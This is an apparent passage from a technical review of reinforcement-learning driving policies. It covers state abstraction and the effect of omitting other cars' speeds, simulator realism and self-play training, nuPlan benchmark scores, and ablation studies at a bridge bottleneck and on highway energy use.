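Some published designs give the policy even less information. In *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) gave their lane-changing policy a grid of occupied and empty cells that reached 15 m ahead and 5 m behind. The policy also received the two previous grids, but the three covered only about a fifth of a second. The fast car in the left lane would not appear in the grid until it was almost alongside.

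The simulator made up for the policy's missing inputs with a separate collision check, which adjusted each car's speed using the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The policy therefore had no braking action. It did not receive the speed of the car ahead, and its grid showed the gap only when that car was within 15 m. At 30 m/s, the check took effect when the gap fell to 23 m, and it capped the car's speed at 1 m/s below that of the car ahead. Behind a car doing 15 m/s, that could mean a drop from 30 to 14 m/s in a single step of about a tenth of a second, which no real brakes can achieve, unless the simulator's car-following formula had already slowed the car. When a simulator removes the consequences of a missing input, researchers cannot tell from the training reward that the policy needed it.

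### When leaving something out costs nothing

The theory of state abstraction treats a simplification as a map $\phi$ from the full states to a smaller set of reduced states. In the example, $\phi$ sends both "70 m ahead at 30 m/s" and "30 m ahead at 15 m/s" to "true". The map loses nothing that matters if any two full states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ satisfy two conditions for every action $a$ and every reduced state $x$:

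$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a)$$

$$\sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = x} T(s' \mid s_1, a) \;=\; \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = x} T(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

Each action must earn the same reward in both states and lead to the same reduced states with the same probabilities. The reduced state then has the Markov property, and the best policy for it is also best for the full state.

Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of State-Action Representations for Autonomous Driving* that a policy should behave the same at any location along a uniform highway and respond only to the relative positions of the vehicles around it. Designers can therefore measure everything relative to the ego vehicle and drop the map coordinates.

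The "car ahead" input fails the test, which requires the conditions to hold across all the states the map merges. Comparing the two cars over a single second doesn't show the failure, because an ego vehicle that keeps its speed hits neither car and the input is still "true" behind both. But the map also merges these states with a third, in which the slow car is only 15 m away. From there, another second at the same speed ends in a collision, so the same action earns a very different reward.

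A policy that receives only the time to collision cannot distinguish situations that need light braking from those that need an emergency stop. The deceleration needed is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With 2 seconds to go, a car closing at 3 m/s needs 0.75 m/s², and a car closing at 30 m/s needs 7.5 m/s². Leurent and colleagues argue that time to collision is what matters for a decision to brake or steer away, since driving fast towards a distant obstacle is much like driving slowly towards a near one. That is roughly right for steering, because a swerve takes about the same time at any closing speed, but it isn't right for braking.

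*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares the strict requirement of exact agreement on rewards and transitions with four looser ones. (MDP stands for Markov decision process.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the guarantees for each. Q-learning, which appears in the table, is the method behind the deep Q-network described earlier.

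| What merged states have in common | Is the best policy for the reduced state also best for the full state? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

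The last row shows a design risk. When a reduced state merges two situations that share the same best action, a good policy for the merged state exists, but training may not find it. Suppose a policy can stay in the right lane behind a slow truck or move left behind a car that will soon speed up. After either choice, the best action is to follow the vehicle ahead, but following the car is worth 10 points and following the truck only 2. If the reduced state merges these two situations, the learner gives them the same value. If moving left also carries a 1-point penalty, the policy will stay behind the truck to avoid it and miss the 8 extra points for following the car.

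No two situations in real traffic are identical, so even the looser conditions rarely hold exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study maps that merge nearly alike states, for which the loss stays within a limit. Rounding the gap to the nearest metre is a harmless example. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the necessary braking is 3.75 m/s² at 30 m and 3.63 m/s² at 31 m. But the "car ahead" input merges a situation that needs no braking with one that needs 3.75 m/s², and these are not nearly alike.

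### How badly a policy without memory can do

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that removing even a little information, by merging just two states, can cause an arbitrarily large loss in performance. Their example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of 1 and leads to the other state, while B earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. In the other state, the roles of A and B are reversed.

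With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that observes the true state earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. A fixed rule without memory must always choose A or always choose B. At best, it earns 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a return of −98. Choosing A or B at random with equal probability gives an expected return of 0, which is better than any fixed rule but far below 100. Larger rewards and penalties can make these differences arbitrarily large.

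Random choice is a poor compromise on the highway. Suppose a policy with the "car ahead" input decides once a second, with equal odds, whether to brake. Behind the slow car, it has two chances to brake before impact, and a quarter of the time it takes neither. If it brakes only at the second chance, it must decelerate at 7.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. Behind the harmless car, it chooses to brake half the time.

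Singh and colleagues built their example to be as bad as possible, and alternating between A and B, a crude use of memory, would recover nearly all of the loss. *Learning Policies with External Memory* observes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many problems with hidden information, although finding the best one can be computationally very hard. These results therefore do not show that a particular driving policy will fail, but a designer cannot assume that a missing speed is a minor defect and has to examine which situations look the same without it.

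### Averages over simulated traffic

Aliasing would reduce performance even if the simulator were a perfect copy of the road. It becomes a problem for transfer because of how the learner fills in the missing information. Singh and colleagues proved that, when the behaviour during training stays fixed, Q-learning with a reduced state $x$ converges to values that satisfy

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid x,a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(x',a')\right]$$

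The bracket contains the immediate reward in the true state $s$ plus the discounted value of what follows. Its weight, $P(s \mid x,a)$, is how often the true state was $s$ when the policy received $x$ and chose $a$ in training. The learned value therefore averages over the hidden true states in the proportions the simulator produced.

A small example makes the consequence clear. Suppose the "car ahead" input is "true", and that keeping speed earns 1 point if the car ahead is harmless and −20 if it is dangerous. Easing off always earns 0.5. If a share $p$ of the cars are dangerous, keeping speed earns on average

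$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-20) = 1 - 21p$$

Keeping speed and easing off both earn an average of 0.5 when the share of dangerous cars is $p = 0.5/21$, or about 2.4 percent. Keeping speed is better only below that share. A policy that receives the gap and the closing speed can keep its speed behind harmless cars and ease off behind dangerous ones, which earns an average of $1 - 0.5p$.

| Share of dangerous cars | Always keep speed | Always ease off | Choose with gap and closing speed |
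|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A policy trained in a simulator where 2 percent of cars are dangerous will keep its speed, because that earns 0.08 points more per decision than slowing down. On a road where 10 percent are dangerous, the same choice loses 1.6 points per decision. The designer could not detect this problem from the simulator's scores, because the policy is the best one possible for that simulator and that input.

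Longer training makes the learner more likely to make the wrong choice. After 1,000 tries at 2 percent danger, the average reward for keeping speed has a standard error of about 0.09, slightly more than its lead of 0.08, so the learner might still choose either action. After a million tries, the standard error is about 0.003, and the learner will reliably keep its speed.

The designer could instead raise the simulator's share of dangerous cars to 10 percent. The learner would then ease off and earn 0.5 on the road, which is much better than −1.1 but well short of 0.95. The share also varies by road and by hour, so no single setting suits both an empty motorway at night and the approach to a queue. A policy that observes the gap and the closing speed follows the same rule in every row of the table, because the rule depends on what is ahead and not on how common each case is. A wrong mix therefore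 does much less damage, provided the simulator contains enough of both cases to learn from.

The policy's own behaviour also affects the mix. Singh and colleagues point out that when information is hidden, the values Q-learning finds depend on how the learner acts during training, unlike with a full state. A learner that still takes random actions will come up close behind slow cars more often than the finished policy. The weights in its averages can therefore be wrong for the finished policy, even in the same simulator.

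Tests in simulation may also make a variable look safe to remove when it isn't. Walsh, Li and Littman propose solving several training tasks and keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them. They warn that this may not be enough if there are few training tasks or the new task is unusual. If every simulated car drives at 28 to 30 m/s, an ego vehicle doing 30 m/s never needs more than 0.07 m/s² of braking to match the speed of a car 30 m ahead, so removing that car's speed from the state makes almost no difference. On a real road, a stationary queue would make that speed the most important input.

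### Errors in learning, on top of the missing input

A learning algorithm may fail to find the best policy that a reduced state allows. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates the loss due to restricting the policy from the loss due to learning, in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The controller observes and adjusts one quantity, while a hidden one keeps pushing it off target. The best memoryless rule has a control cost only 10.4 percent higher than the ideal controller's. But a standard learning algorithm, started at that rule, moved away from it in all six runs. Its average update reaches zero only when the rule reacts about fifteen times as strongly, where the control cost is 35 percent higher than that of the best memoryless rule.

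The algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their long-run cost. In Gözel's problem, the controller's corrections and the hidden pushes cancel out on average, so deviations from the target seem to persist whatever the controller does. The critic has no term for the hidden quantity, so its estimates treat this persistence as an effect of the deviations themselves. At the best memoryless rule, it estimates that cost rises by 16.7 times the square of the deviation, when the true multiple is 1.11, and the actor then overreacts to every deviation. Counting real costs over more steps before relying on the critic's estimate solved the problem, while adding a memory of past observations did not solve it in Gözel's experiments.

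These percentages come from a smooth system with no collisions, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in traffic. They do suggest that when a policy with a reduced state drives badly, the input may be good enough and the training method may be at fault.

Simulators allow a direct remedy because they contain the full state even when the policy does not receive it. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses training in which the critic receives the full state and the policy keeps its usual inputs. The upper limit it derives on the error remaining after a finite amount of training normally includes terms due to aliasing, but these disappear when the critic has the full state. This helps the learner get closer to the best policy for the reduced state. In the car, however, the policy still receives only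 the reduced state, so it responds to the slow car 30 m ahead exactly as it does to the harmless one at 70 m.

### Speeds the policy had but could not use

Supplying the missing speeds is not enough if training leaves out the situations where they matter. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained a deep Q-network to drive a truck among 25 cars on a simulated highway. The policy received the position and relative speed of every vehicle within 200 m. The cars' desired speeds in training were between 15 and 35 m/s, and the trained policy collided only occasionally in ordinary test runs.

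The researchers then placed a stopped car in the truck's lane. The truck was travelling at 25 m/s and could have stopped in 78 m by braking at its maximum of 4 m/s², well within its 200 m sensor range. The policy braked too late to avoid a crash. In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, and the policy changed lanes in front of it, causing a collision. At the truck's top speed of 25 m/s, the car's scaled relative speed would have been 1.5, although the designers had scaled all inputs to lie between −1 and 1. The policy received the correct speed but had not encountered such a value in training.

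This is a serious problem for the view that missing inputs cause every failure, but the remedy the researchers tested depends on those inputs. They trained ten networks instead of one and treated an action as unsafe when the networks' estimates of its value differed too much. The resulting policy braked hard as soon as the stopped car came within range, and it waited for the fast car to pass before changing lanes. Without the speeds, the car doing 55 m/s would have looked like one doing 30 m/s. All ten networks would have received a familiar input, and nothing in it would have made their estimates differ.

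### Caution and its price

One reply is that a cautious enough policy can tolerate aliasing by treating any input that might mean danger as though it does. Designers can encourage this caution with a larger penalty in the reward. In the example with the 20-point penalty, easing off is the better choice once 2.4 percent of cars are dangerous. A 100-point penalty lowers that threshold to about 0.5 percent, which leaves much more room for error in the simulator's mix of dangerous and safe cars. Designers can also supply past observations or add a safety layer, though both restore some of the missing information.

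An experiment supports the reply. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained policies to drive 150 m along a straight road in CARLA, behind two cars that braked occasionally. Each policy controlled only the throttle and brake, and its main input was a simplified view from above. In some training runs, the researchers erased cars from this view, such as the car directly ahead or both cars. Policies trained with the unreliable view learned to drive defensively without being told to.

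The defensive policy sometimes drove slowly even when its view was complete, because it could not tell when that was the case. When Grabowsky and colleagues told the policy which kind of omission was occurring, it generally finished faster and still took account of the risk. A real car would probably gain less, because it would have to estimate when its own sensors were unreliable, whereas the warning in the experiment was always correct.

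On a highway, a policy that receives only "car ahead within 80 m" must allow for a stationary car at that distance. To stop within 80 m at a comfortable 2 m/s², it can drive no faster than about 18 m/s, so a 100 km journey takes 93 minutes instead of the 56 minutes it takes at 30 m/s. Alternatively, it can drive at 30 m/s and drop back whenever the input is "true", keeping a gap of at least 80 m. Intelligent Driver Model cars with the parameters of Jang and colleagues settle about 58 m apart at that speed. If every car kept 80 m instead, a lane would carry about 1,270 cars an hour instead of about 1,710. Other drivers would also move into the gap, and each one would make the policy drop back again.

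*Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its policy learned to copy an expert controller without the expert's information about traffic further ahead. The policy often slowed down more than the expert would have and let the vehicle in front pull away.

Easing off gently would annoy other drivers less, but it would not be safe. The 0.5 points for easing off are justified only if it prevents a crash behind every car. Behind the slow car 30 m ahead, slowing at 1 m/s² only delays the impact from 2 seconds to about 2.2. A policy that can't tell this case from the harmless one must brake at 3.75 m/s² in both to be safe.

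If the ego vehicle brakes at that rate 70 m behind the harmless car, it takes 2.3 seconds to open the gap to 80 m and slows from 30 to about 21 m/s, for no reason the driver behind it could anticipate. If that driver brakes just as hard but starts later, the gap between them shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it shrinks by 13 m, so a driver following 10 m behind would hit the ego vehicle. A simulated driver that copied the braking without delay would lose none of its gap, and a policy trained in front of such drivers could learn that sudden braking carries no risk of being hit from behind.

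## The case that simulated traffic is the larger problem

A policy could learn this false lesson about braking even if it received the exact speed and distance of every nearby car, because the error comes from how the simulated drivers behave. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, argue that car-following formulas, rule-based cars and recorded traffic rarely create situations in which drivers have to coordinate. If that is the main weakness of simulators, designers should improve the simulated traffic before they improve the policy's inputs.

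### What formula-driven cars leave out

A car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. It does not slow down to let someone merge, edge forward to claim a gap, or misjudge a distance. The model sets only acceleration, so these cars never cut in late unless the simulator adds a separate rule for lane changes.

A policy can learn to exploit such drivers. Suppose the ego vehicle, doing 20 m/s, changes lanes 15 m in front of a car doing 30 m/s. With the parameters of Jang and colleagues, the formula makes that car brake at about 100 m/s², which is physically impossible. Even if the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s², the car avoids a collision because it brakes at once and uses up only 6.25 m of the gap. A human who takes one second to react has 5 m left and must then brake at 10 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Training therefore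 rewards a lane change that would cause a crash on the road, because in the simulator it saves time and carries no penalty.

Robot air hockey is a clear example of this kind of overfitting. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by an average of 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent that had also trained against itself. The comparison with traffic is loose because other drivers are not trying to beat the ego vehicle, but they do behave in many ways that a single formula never produces.

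### Training against copies of the policy

In self-play, one policy controls many or all of the cars in the simulator and learns from the experience of each, so the traffic improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early demonstration of this method for driving. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW that runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the team's price of under $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000.

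Copies of one policy could easily drive as uniformly as formula-driven cars. To prevent this, GIGAFLOW gives each driver its own random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against traffic. Each driver receives its own weights as inputs but not its neighbours', so the policy has to handle other drivers with unknown habits. For a test or a real drive, designers can set the weights to those of a careful driver.

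The amount of training also mattered. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, cars in the leftmost lane got through only some of the time, but after 90 million km every car got through reliably. Self-play also puts the policy in bad positions that it must recover from, which are rare in recordings of good drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a planner that starts near the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the version trained to imitate recorded driving drifts off the road.

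The GIGAFLOW policy, trained without any human driving data, beat the best previous results on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed about 104 to the benchmark's own formula-driven cars, some of which swerved into the policy's car. Formula-driven cars can be too accommodating in other situations, but these can steer into a vehicle that was not there in the recording, because they follow the recorded paths of human drivers and take only their speed from the formula.

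The policy also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in a long simulated test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with a US figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence about safety on the road because every driver in the simulated test was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set to favour safety.

### What nuPlan scores can reveal

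Much of the evidence since GIGAFLOW comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of human driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and a score from 0 to 100 combines progress, safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The other road users repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive mode, while the Intelligent Driver Model controls most of the other vehicles in the reactive mode.

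*TerraZero*, from the company Applied Intuition, criticises GIGAFLOW for training on variants of a few synthetic maps and for leaving out hazards such as construction zones and crash sites. Its own simulator uses maps of real cities and mixes copies of the policy with scripted road users. These include parked cars, jaywalkers, clusters of crashed vehicles, and formula-driven cars that can switch between cautious and assertive driving during a test. On nuPlan, *DriveZero*, from the car maker Xiaomi, instead trains a policy that controls only the ego vehicle, among formula-driven cars and recorded traffic.

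The scores below are for nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenarios, in reactive mode.

| Planner | Other vehicles in training | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Intelligent Driver Model | No training | 77.33 |
| GIGAFLOW | Copies of the policy | 93.8 |
| *TerraZero* | Copies and scripted road users | 94.19 |
| *DriveZero*, policy alone | Formula-driven and recorded traffic | 94.25 |
| *DriveZero*, with search | Formula-driven and recorded traffic | 94.53 |

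Without search, the three learned policies score within half a point of each other, although they trained in very different traffic. A gap that small is hard to interpret, because published scores for a single planner can differ by more. CaRL, a reinforcement-learning planner that Jaeger and colleagues published in 2025, scores 93.12 in the DriveZero comparison and 90.60 in the TerraZero comparison, on nominally the same test.

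DriveZero's headline result is a mean score of 93.57 over six tests (three sets of scenarios, each in both modes). This is the score of the policy that receives structured data about traffic, not the camera-based planner that Xiaomi trained from it. The score also relies on a search step, which samples up to 63 alternatives to the policy's preferred action, simulates each a few steps ahead, and switches only if one is clearly better. Without search, the mean is 93.01. Replaying the recorded human drive scores about 83 on average, but this is a poor measure of human skill because a recording cannot respond when the cars around it behave differently.

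DriveZero also reports that self-play on nuPlan brought little gain. It attributes this to the benchmark's own cars, which follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so more natural interaction earns no extra points. If that is right, nuPlan cannot show whether unrealistic traffic is the larger problem, because a policy trained among formula-driven cars is tested among similar ones, and any habits that exploit them will raise its score.

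In late 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source version of the GIGAFLOW approach, with training code and trained policies (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). This version trains only on CARLA's synthetic maps, needs one GPU instead of eight, and matches the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero. Other researchers can now check the results more easily by changing the simulated drivers and measuring the effect.

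### Conventions that human drivers do not share

Copies of a policy can learn to avoid each other by following rules that human drivers would not expect. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found this in a policy they hope to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They set two copies on a collision course at junctions where the car on the side road was supposed to give way. The copies avoided a collision in all 63 scenarios, but in 59 percent of them the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. A human on the main road would expect to go first, so a policy with this habit could cause a crash when it enters from the side road.

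Sisask and colleagues gave the policy no reward for yielding, which partly explains how it behaved at intersections. The policy also sometimes drove around a red light through the oncoming lane because of another gap in the reward, as the simulated stop line covered only the policy's own lane. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW, but both networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had much less training. Both policies received the positions and speeds of up to 63 objects within 100 m, so missing speeds cannot explain their behavior at intersections. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too much on other vehicles to cooperate and crash too often for real roads.

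Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried to prevent such private conventions with a small amount of human driving. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, and then trained a second policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from the first. The second policy minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

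Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual loss of proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For an observation $o$, $\tau$ gives the imitation network's probability for each action $a$, and $\pi$ gives the new policy's. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much human likeness counts, and a value of 0.06 worked well. If the only choice is whether to brake, and the imitation network brakes with probability 0.9, the sum is about 0.04 when the new policy brakes with probability 0.8 and about 1.76 when it brakes with probability 0.1. Training therefore favours such a large departure from human behaviour only if it earns enough extra reward to outweigh the larger penalty.

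The researchers then tested their policies in 10,000 new scenarios, among copies of the same policy and among recorded human traffic.

| Training method | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded cars | Goals reached among recorded cars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play only | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
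| Training among recorded cars, with human penalty | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

The second row is the best evidence here that traffic matters in its own right. The policy and its inputs stayed the same, but its collision rate tripled when the other cars were no longer copies of it. With the human penalty, the rate started lower but still more than doubled. The self-play policy trained with the penalty reached the most goals, while the policy trained among recorded cars had the fewest collisions with them.

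The size of the benefit is uncertain, because recorded cars do not react. Some of the collisions would not have happened with real drivers, who could have braked. The test may also unfairly favor the human penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the original driver's path, where the recorded cars had already left room for a vehicle.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also report that the penalty reduced the average distance from the recorded human path by about 60 percent. This distance is a weak measure of good driving. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives the example of a human who drove at 100 km/h. A policy that stays in its lane at a safe 70 km/h ends up an average of 18.75 m from the recorded positions, while one that matches the human's speed but swerves off the road is only 0.90 m away.

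Later work suggests that a little human data helps most when there are few training maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies among formula-driven cars and counted the collisions that were the policy's fault. With 100 training maps, pure self-play led to such collisions in 28.9 percent of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8 percent, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 percent. With 10,000 maps and no human data, the figure was 3.2 percent. Adding maps reduced collisions more than adding human data did, though the test could not detect whether the policies had learned habits that only human drivers would find strange.

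*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. The reason, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky also give, is that a policy that only maximises its reward may become unpredictable to people and fail to coordinate with them.

### What these policies observe and where they have driven

This success doesn't support leaving out other cars' speeds, because the policies either receive those speeds or have enough information to work them out.

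| Policy | Information about neighbours | Reported driving |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Size, position, heading and velocity of nearby road users | Simulation only |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Positions and speeds of visible vehicles within 80 m | Simulation only |
| Sisask and colleagues | Size, position, heading and speed of up to 63 objects within 100 m | Simulation only |
| *TerraZero* | Up to 20 road users within 50 m | Simulated benchmarks |
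| *DriveZero* | Up to 96 road users, each over five moments | Simulation and a small real fleet |

TerraZero lists a less detailed map, a single goal and a smaller neighbourhood as the ways its inputs are simpler than GIGAFLOW's, and does not mention leaving out speeds. Its 50 m range suits city streets better than motorways. A car doing 30 m/s that first detects a stationary queue at 50 m would have to brake at 9 m/s² to stop in time. DriveZero's five moments span 0.8 seconds, long enough to estimate a neighbour's speed and whether it is braking.

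Even these long lists leave things out. In GIGAFLOW, the policy does not receive other drivers' acceleration, goals or reward weights. GIGAFLOW also adds noise to the policy's information about its own vehicle and hides parts of the scene. Its success is evidence that a policy can cope without knowing other drivers' intentions when it can observe how their vehicles move.

Of the five, only DriveZero has a reported drive in real traffic, the city demonstration described earlier. That drive used a different version from the one that scored 93.57. Xiaomi trained the road version on its own driving logs with self-play, because recorded and formula-driven cars do not respond to the ego vehicle as real drivers do. That choice reflects the developers' judgement about traffic, but they published no road comparison with a version trained without self-play.

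Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their approach on both CARLA and nuPlan, but left transfer to a real car to future work. They accept that nobody can claim the approach works in the physical world until someone has done this. KE:SAI, one of the organisations behind OpenGigaflow, plans to study problems such as sensor noise and calibration in real-world tests with its research vehicle.

### Whether varied traffic can make up for a missing speed

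Varied traffic is most useful to a policy that can tell one driver from another. Suppose the ego vehicle, at 25 m/s, begins to merge 20 m in front of a car doing 30 m/s. One driver brakes at 2 m/s² to let it in, and another holds a steady speed. After one second, the closing speed is 3 m/s with the first driver and 5 m/s with the second. A policy that receives this speed can learn to complete the merge in the first case and pull back in the second. It could not learn this among formula-driven cars that always make room once a vehicle enters their lane.

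A policy that receives only the gap has much less information, because after one second the gaps are 16 m and 15 m. If it remembers earlier gaps, it can tell the two drivers apart a second later, when the gaps are 14 m and 10 m. A policy whose only input is whether a car is within 80 m cannot tell them apart, however many kinds of driver its training includes.

This limit applies to any mix of traffic. For a single decision, let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ when the true traffic state is $s$, and let $x$ be the reduced state that the policy receives. Then

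$$\sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,Q(s,a)$$

The left side is the average result for a policy that observes $s$ and chooses the best action each time. The right side is the best average result for a policy that observes only $x$ and must take the same action in every state that can occur with it. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best in all of those states. Changing the simulated drivers changes the probabilities and the values on both sides.

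More varied traffic can even make a missing input more harmful. In the earlier example with a 20-point penalty for a dangerous car, leaving out the gap and closing speed lowered the score by about 0.2 points per decision when 1 percent of cars were dangerous, and by almost 0.5 points when 5 percent were.

More realistic simulated traffic therefore cannot supply the speed missing from a reduced state, but it can still make the policy safer by teaching it the single response that works best across a realistic mix of drivers.

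## What happens when neighbour information is removed or restored

In theory, leaving a speed out of the state can seriously harm a policy's driving, but the size of the effect in a given simulator or on a given road has to be measured. Researchers measure it with an ablation, in which they remove one input, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. The comparison is fairest if they retrain the policy without the input, because a policy that loses an input after training may drive badly only because it never learned to do without it. Several ablations have found small drops in performance, but they mostly removed information about distant traffic. The policies kept the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it, so these results are not evidence that a policy can do without those two inputs.

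### Local sensing at a bridge bottleneck

In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) trained automated cars on a simplified SUMO model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. If too many cars enter the merge at once, a jam forms and fewer get through. The automated cars earned a reward for every vehicle that left the road, so they had to learn when to wait.

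The researchers trained separate policies on three lists of inputs. Each list included the car's own speed and position and the number of vehicles in the bottleneck. The shortest list added the speed of the car ahead, the gap to it, and a waiting time suggested by a hand-designed controller. The middle list also included the average speeds on three stretches of road. The longest list kept those averages but replaced the data on the car ahead with the speeds and distances of the nearest cars ahead and behind in every lane. The table shows how many vehicles got through per hour when 3,500 per hour arrived. Without automated cars, about 1,550 got through.

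| Share of cars automated | Car ahead and bottleneck count | With average speeds added | With cars in every lane |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

With 5 percent of cars automated, the choice of list made no measurable difference, because results for a single list varied by 80 vehicles or more. With 40 percent automated, 156 more vehicles per hour got through with the longest list than with the shortest. The longest list also marks which neighbours are automated, which is probably more useful when more cars are automated.

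Vinitsky and colleagues then removed the bottleneck count and the average speeds from the longest list, leaving only what a car could measure with its own sensors. With 10 percent of cars automated, this reduced traffic flow by about 100 vehicles per hour. The policy still did far better than uncontrolled traffic, and about as well as the policy with the shortest list. Knowing how full the bottleneck was and having a suggested waiting time therefore helped about as much as data on the cars in all the other lanes.

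In another test, the researchers limited the range at which trained policies could detect other cars to 140 m or 20 m, without retraining them. Policies trained with varying shares of automated cars lost little performance. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that these policies relied more on the bottleneck totals than on individual neighbours. The limit was also less severe than it sounds, because when no car was within range, the policy received a made-up one exactly at the limit, travelling at 5 m/s. With the 20 m limit, a car 60 m ahead therefore appeared to be 20 m ahead, which is an error on the cautious side. Filling the empty slots with −1 instead gave worse results.

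These results describe traffic flow, not safety. The policy controlled the car only on the stretch just before the merge. Everywhere else, SUMO's car-following formula controlled it using the true gap and speeds. Vinitsky and colleagues report no collision rates. They also kept only the best of 35 training runs for each design, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to luck.

### Copying a better-informed controller

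Imitation learning is another way to measure how much an input helps. Designers build an expert controller that receives the input, then train a second controller to copy the expert without it. In a part of Jang and colleagues' article written by Zhe Fu, the expert received live average speeds from further down the highway, while the imitator received data only about its own car and the car ahead. Whenever the imitator reached an unfamiliar situation during training, it also learned from the action the expert would have taken there.

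Over ten simulated scenarios, the expert cut energy use by an average of 16.57 percent and the imitator by 14.50 percent, so the imitator achieved about seven-eighths of the savings with only local sensing. It made up for part of the missing information by leaving larger gaps and slowing down more gently. The expert did slightly better where traffic speed changed sharply and often.

*Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* found an even smaller loss and tested the effect of memory. It simulated a mile of Interstate 210 with 5 percent of vehicles automated. The expert received the speed of traffic downstream, while the imitator received its own speed, the leader's speed and the gap between them, plus the same three values from five earlier moments, two seconds apart.

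| Controller | Fuel economy (mpg) | Average size of accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human drivers only | 29.6 | 0.604 |
| Expert with downstream speed | 34.5 | 0.242 |
| Imitator with past observations | 34.4 | 0.240 |
| Imitator without past observations | About the same | 0.278 |

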